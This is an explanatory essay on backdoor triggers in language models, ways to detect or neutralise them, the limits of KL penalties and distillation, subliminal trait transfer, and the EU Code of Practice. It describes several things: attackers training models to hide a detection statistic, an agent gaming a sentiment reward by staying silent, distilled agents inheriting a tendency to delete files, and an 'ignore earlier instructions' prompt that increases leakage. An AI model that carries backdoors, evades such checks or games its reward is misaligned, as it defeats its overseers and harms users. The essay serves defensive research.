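The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. An attacker would plant V's trigger by choosing training data in which twenty 1s in a row are common. A defender who samples random words would see one trigger in a million words. Kaneko treats finding representative triggers as a separate problem, which access to the weights doesn't solve by itself.

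A scanner from Microsoft tries to extract poisoned training examples from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models memorise many of these examples and often reproduce them when the prompt contains only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The scanner generates 510 outputs this way, using different sampling settings, and looks for recurring strings.

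It then tests pieces of these strings on ordinary questions. Three signs suggest that a piece is a real trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less random, and the usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to repeat a fixed phrase after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the other text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger.

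Many of these triggers were also less precise than V's. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the planted phrase about half the time, so an auditor didn't need the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make the trigger more precise. They tested mainly fixed strings, and their method has no formal guarantee.

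### Triggers that are ideas

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's premise, but not of the full scanner, on a model whose trigger involved obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, and it would not have set off the behaviour.

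Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, assuming the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger can be easy to recognise even when searching for it fails. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked every entry by how often it produced the unwanted behaviour. The ranking identified the trigger wherever the planted behaviour worked reliably.

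Three methods had to construct the trigger themselves, using gradients to improve a prompt step by step, and none of them ever recovered it. Instead, they produced general-purpose jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. No method exposed every planted behaviour, but many poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could make an auditor suspicious.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

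An auditor who has the original model can look for a trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model was fine-tuned to respond to should stand out.

The raw scores are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this comparison ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

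With the method fixed in advance, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, across two kinds of model. Khilar notes that the tests used one artificial task and no model above half a billion parameters. The weight changes also only correlate with the trigger, since restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the planted behaviour working 97% of the time.

The method also failed when the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to suppress it, without weakening the planted behaviour. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but no longer overall. Reporting the top token from each part would have revealed the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

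### Removing a difference without finding it

A defender can sometimes cancel the effect of a trigger without knowing what it is. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

V is a simple case. If we know that the right answer is the same for every word, as it is for R, we can ignore the user's word, run V on random words of twenty inputs, and return the most common answer. A user who sends twenty 1s will then almost certainly get "ok", even though we never found the trigger.

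The general idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. In an example from the 2024 paper, a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y more reliably:

1. Choose a random number u.
2. Use the program to compute x + u and y − u.
3. Use it again to add the two results. The u's cancel, which leaves x + y.
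4. Repeat with new values of u and take the most common answer.

All three calculations are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. When n is large, the most common answer among 101 repetitions is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

The same approach works for a machine learning model if its average accuracy is good and the true answers are close to a suitable kind of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It needs only black-box access and doesn't depend on the trainer being honest. The answer it gives would be almost the same whether or not anyone had tampered with the model, but it is not necessarily the one the original model would have given.

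Nobody knows of a similar structure in text prediction. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

### Detecting a trigger when someone uses it

A defender could also wait for a trigger to arrive and try to recognise it then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

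1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

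The trigger has to be chosen at random after the original function is chosen. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an original that already gives an odd answer at the trigger and "alter" it by removing that answer. The defender could not tell which version came first.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn the function again from random examples and predict its output on the given input. If the prediction differs from the actual output, the input is probably a trigger. The defender repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

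Suppose the defender knows that each function answers "no" on exactly one twenty-bit word. Almost all random examples will be labeled "ok", so the defender predicts "ok" for a new random input and raises an alarm if the answer is "no". A false alarm happens only if that input is the original function's own "no" word, which has a probability of about one in a million. A rare trigger is hard to find by random testing, but here rarity helps the defender because the examples are less likely to include altered answers.

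How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The VC dimension is 1 in this example, because no function answers "no" on two words. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's error rate is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Large neural networks can have an enormous VC dimension, so the guarantee requires an extremely small ε.

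With limited computing power, any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend, but the reverse isn't true. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree. For the much broader class of all circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence always works. That result concerns the hardest circuits in the class and leaves open whether the networks that ordinary training produces are easier to defend.

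## Does training a model to match a reference make the two interchangeable?

Developers often train a model to match a reference instead of searching for differences afterwards. Distillation trains a student to match its teacher, and a KL penalty discourages a fine-tuned model from diverging from its original. A low final loss is evidence that the two models behave similarly, but only on average over the histories seen in training. They may behave quite differently on other histories, and even models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training.

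### What the loss measures

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a typical distillation loss. The student continues a piece of text, the teacher supplies its own next-token distribution at every position, and training lowers

loss = (1/N) Σ KL(student ‖ teacher),

where the sum covers the N histories in a batch of the student's texts. If the teacher writes the texts instead, the average covers the teacher's histories, and the student gets no correction after mistakes that the teacher doesn't make.

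The KL penalty described earlier is an average of the same kind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the expected value of

reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ reference)

over the training prompts and the new policy's answers, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training software often estimates the KL term from the sampled tokens alone, using the log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to each one.

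Small differences between two models' next-token distributions can add up over a long text, even if they are bounded on every history and not just low on average. Suppose the total variation distance between the distributions is at most 0.001 on every history. We can couple the models so that they generate the same token as often as possible. At each step they then diverge with probability at most 0.001, so they generate the same 1,000-token text with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and different texts with probability up to about 0.63.

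Some pairs of models reach this limit. If the reference always answers "ok" and the new model answers "no" with probability 0.001 at every step, about 63% of the new model's 1,000-token texts contain a "no". For 10,000 tokens the figure is over 99.99%, and for texts of unlimited length the behavioural distance is 1. Other pairs stay far below the limit. If the reference picks "ok" with probability 0.5 at each step and the new model with probability 0.501, the total variation distance between their 1,000-token texts is only about 0.025, because the average increase in "ok"s is small compared with the random variation in their number.

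As with R and V, an average can hide one large difference. Suppose a model copies its reference except on one prompt in a million, where it always gives an answer that the reference gives with probability 10⁻⁹. The KL divergence is ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 nats on that prompt, but only about 0.00002 nats averaged over all prompts. If the sample doesn't include that prompt, the measured divergence is zero.

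The penalty can still discourage such a change if the prompt does come up in training. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

reference(y) · e^(reward(y)/β).

Suppose the unusual answer gets one more unit of reward than any other. Its probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 0.00002 with β = 0.1, and to about 0.99 with β = 0.04. The penalty keeps the answer unlikely only if the extra reward is less than about 20.7 times β.

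Under the same formula, no finite reward lowers a probability to exactly zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal policy therefore does too. A policy that produces fewer of them than the optimal policy has a lower penalised reward.

Very large errors in the reward can overwhelm a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this can happen when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, suppose a faulty reward model gives a billion points to an output that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference. Moving 0.1% of the probability to that output raises the average reward by about a million points but raises the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats.

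### When the reference is only a prediction of people

The reference for a KL penalty is usually a language model trained to predict human text. Developers may trust the people who wrote the text, but the penalty compares the new policy with the model's predictions of what they would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty may not prevent new behaviour in a capable agent.

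One reason is that two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence without being close to each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, a predictor gives it probability 0.001 because the data don't rule it out, and an agent copies the predictor exactly. The divergence from agent to predictor is 0 and from person to predictor is about 0.001, but the divergence from agent to person is infinite.

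R and V show how an agent could exploit this. Suppose a predictor learns from a demonstrator who behaves like R, on inputs that never contain 111. R and V fit this data equally well, so more of it doesn't change their relative odds. Say the predictor gives V a probability of 1/1,024 and R the rest. When 111 arrives, an agent that answers "no" diverges from the predictor by log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats. That answer rules out R, so the predictor gives "no" probability 1 at every later step. The agent can then answer "no" forever without diverging any further, although the demonstrator never would.

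Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor:

1. The predictor considers every policy that a program can compute. Each extra bit of program length halves the policy's initial weight.
2. Choose an event that has never happened. For every program, another program behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the highest achievable reward.
3. The second program needs Δ extra bits, mainly to describe the event and the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, so the modified programs keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
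4. After the event, an agent can therefore follow the reward-seeking policy for a total KL cost of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

More training data helps only because some simple events that had never happened before occur, which leaves fewer of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

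The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. No real system can run the idealised predictor, and the agent must be capable enough to find a policy with nearly maximal reward. The result is worrying only if such policies are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want.

An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. The agent's total KL divergence from the reference was capped at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat cap, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. The first few silences used up much of the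 20 nats, and further silence added little divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged this agent better than the unmodified model in only 11.3% of comparisons.

Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget didn't make silence less common, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total divergence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch a predictor to a simple, unusual pattern with little total divergence. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple.

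*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes another way to understand the KL penalty. Training with the penalty has the same optimum as a Bayesian update of the original predictor, with the reward as evidence and β controlling the size of the update. On this view, the trained model still predicts text, but text of a kind that earns a high reward. The difficulty remains, because such an update can also favour V over R if V's answers earn more.

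Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under such a limit raises the probability of only actions that maximise expected reward, even if the reference imitates the trusted person perfectly. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If R and V are both plausible after 111, "ok" and "no" each get probability 0, so the predictor asks for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible explanations, any policy within a KL budget of this predictor is also within that budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate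 such a predictor efficiently for large models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training a student to match its teacher on one kind of text can also change its behaviour on another. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves.
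2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student 50 questions about topics such as its favourite animal, 100 times each.

Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the adapter they trained. They found no such effect in Llama 3.1.

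Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument treats the teacher's trait as a small change Δ to those weights:

1. For small changes, a model's outputs on the training prompts change by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight.
2. The student starts without Δ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference from the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size.
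3. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

If some of the same weights affect both numbers and animals, learning the teacher's numbers can also shift the student's favourite animal. If the teacher and student start from different weights, the third step no longer follows, because Δ may not have the same effect in the student.

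Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter, using Pythia, a family of small language models. They gave each teacher a favourite animal and trained students on numbers the teacher generated. Control students were trained on numbers from an unaltered model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those students.

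| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

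Shared starting weights made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but they weren't necessary. Tang and colleagues found that 5,010 students with different weights and data order ranked above every control, when chance would rarely produce more than 586. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argued two months earlier that the weights must match. That paper treats the teacher as a nearly random network that encodes a preference as arbitrary number patterns, which only a model with the same internal structure can decode.

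Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adapters. In their experiments, adapters of intermediate size gave the strongest transfer, and training all the weights gave none. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt. It did so in 13.0% of answers with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The training prompt acted much like a trigger, so an auditor who used a different prompt could easily have missed the change.

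### Why screening the data fails

The filter in these experiments looks for examples that reveal the trait, but the trait can transfer even when no single example reveals it. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their training data with random ones, drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. An auditor could notice that some numbers were unusually common, but nothing in a list of numbers connects them with an animal. In OLMo models, the frequencies preserved only 5% to 36% of the transfer, so most of the signal there must come from something else in the data.

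In some distillation methods, the teacher writes no text that could be screened. Tang and colleagues had students write the training texts and removed any that mentioned the animal, but the teacher's preference still reached the students through its next-token probabilities. Most of the changes among the teacher's ten most likely tokens were unrelated to animals, yet excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer without eliminating it.

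Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted it. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

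The same problem affects agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then completed safe tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "wipe". On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs.

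Neither the keyword filter nor a language model that audited the records prevented the transfer. However, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the teacher's 400 records in three runs, compared with at least 397 for control teachers. The number of discarded records was therefore a warning sign, even though the records it kept looked harmless.

Methods that use the model itself can sometimes recover traits that a reader can't see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the change in a student's weights, without using the training data. It also describes earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data, and work in which students inherited backdoors.

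### Equivalent parts in a larger system

An engineer who replaces one model with another inside a product wants the product to behave as before. Process theorists call an equivalence a *congruence* if replacing any part of a system with an equivalent part yields a system equivalent to the original.

Bisimilar Moore machines are interchangeable when the surrounding software only sends inputs and reads outputs. If a controller in state c uses R and an engineer substitutes W, we can pair the combined state (c, r) with each of (c, w0), (c, w1) and (c, w2). Since R and W give the same answers, the controller makes the same move and sends the same next input in both systems. The combined systems then reach another pair of this form, so the pairs are a bisimulation. If two models match only within a tolerance, the guarantee weakens as the software uses the model more, because small differences accumulate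 over tokens.

Further training, however, can make identically behaving models differ, because it acts on their internals. Suppose a simple training rule corrects a wrong answer by changing the output of the machine's current state. We train R and W, which behave identically beforehand, on one example in which the answer after 11 should be "no". R has only one state, so it now answers "no" to everything. In W, training changes only the output of w2, so W still answers "ok" at the start.

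The same thing can happen with gradient descent. Two networks that compute abx, one with a = b = 1 and the other with a = 10 and b = 0.1, give equal outputs for every x. A small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. The second therefore starts to learn a new target about 50 times as fast.

This problem can arise when engineers merge an adapter into a model's weights. The merged and unmerged models compute the same function, apart from rounding. But if an engineer trains all the weights of the merged model and only the adapter of the unmerged one, the two can learn different things from the same examples.

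A model trained to match a reference can still respond differently to further training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studies *unlearning*, which tries to remove a skill or knowledge from a trained model. The researchers removed skills such as Korean or multiplication and division from language models, but the models relearned them quickly when fine-tuned on them. The researchers also distilled the unlearned models into students with random starting weights. The students showed the same unlearning behaviour but relearned the skills substantially more slowly.

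An auditor who saw only that both models failed at arithmetic could have treated teacher and student as interchangeable, but someone planning to release the weights would have had good reason to prefer the student. The likely explanation is that unlearning leaves hidden traces of the skill in the teacher's weights, which a student with fresh weights doesn't inherit. The two models' outputs were only similar, so the evidence that exactly equal outputs aren't enough comes from the abx example.

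Other differences between unlearned models can be revealed with only a new prompt. *DUET* (2026) compares a model whose prompt tells it to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter with a student distilled from it. On a measure of how much of the unwanted knowledge appears in the answers, the prompted model scored 4.52 and the student 5.98. When an instruction to ignore earlier instructions was added, the prompted model scored 37.62 and the student 7.27. The two models were never equivalent, and the plain questions had not revealed the difference, so this was not a failure of congruence.

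A stricter definition of equivalence could include further training by treating each training example as another kind of input and the weights as part of the state. Under that definition, R and W are not equivalent, because after training on the same single example they give different answers at the start. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units would remain equivalent, because ordinary gradient descent makes the same changes to corresponding units in both.

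### A rule for carrying evidence over

Regulators also have to decide when evidence about one model can count for another. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses this in its "similarly safe or safer model" provision. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The provision is in a chapter that applies to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.

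If a company shows that a model meets the criteria for a risk, it doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation of the model for that risk. If the model meets the criteria for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update its safety report every six months. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

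The comparison needs a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions.

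| Subject | Wording in the Code | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the risk could arise | The company does "not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" | No difference found |
| Scores on light-weight benchmarks | "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference | Within a tolerance, on the chosen tests |
| Design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | "no known differences" that could be "reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase" in the risk | No difference found |

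None of these conditions requires exact equivalence, because requiring it would exclude almost every new model. Only the benchmark condition involves a numerical comparison, and it works in one direction, so a weaker model can qualify by comparison with a stronger one even if their behaviour differs greatly. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

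The strength of a "no difference found" claim depends on how thoroughly the company compared the two models. The third condition mentions only known differences, and a less careful company may miss some that a thorough one would find. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about scores and characteristics. But light-weight benchmarks are unlikely to expose a rare trigger or a trait that appears only under one system prompt.

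Tolerances can also add up over a series of models. If each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the last, the tenth scores ten points higher than the original reference. The requirement that a newer reference have completed the full assessment limits this problem but may not prevent it, since the wording seems to allow a model that skipped external evaluation to become the next reference.

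The Code allows for the possibility that further training makes earlier evidence about a model outdated. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, lists further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies as one of the grounds for updating its safety report. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the update and a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

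Evidence can also lapse because of new findings about the reference. If a reference loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped for the newer model.
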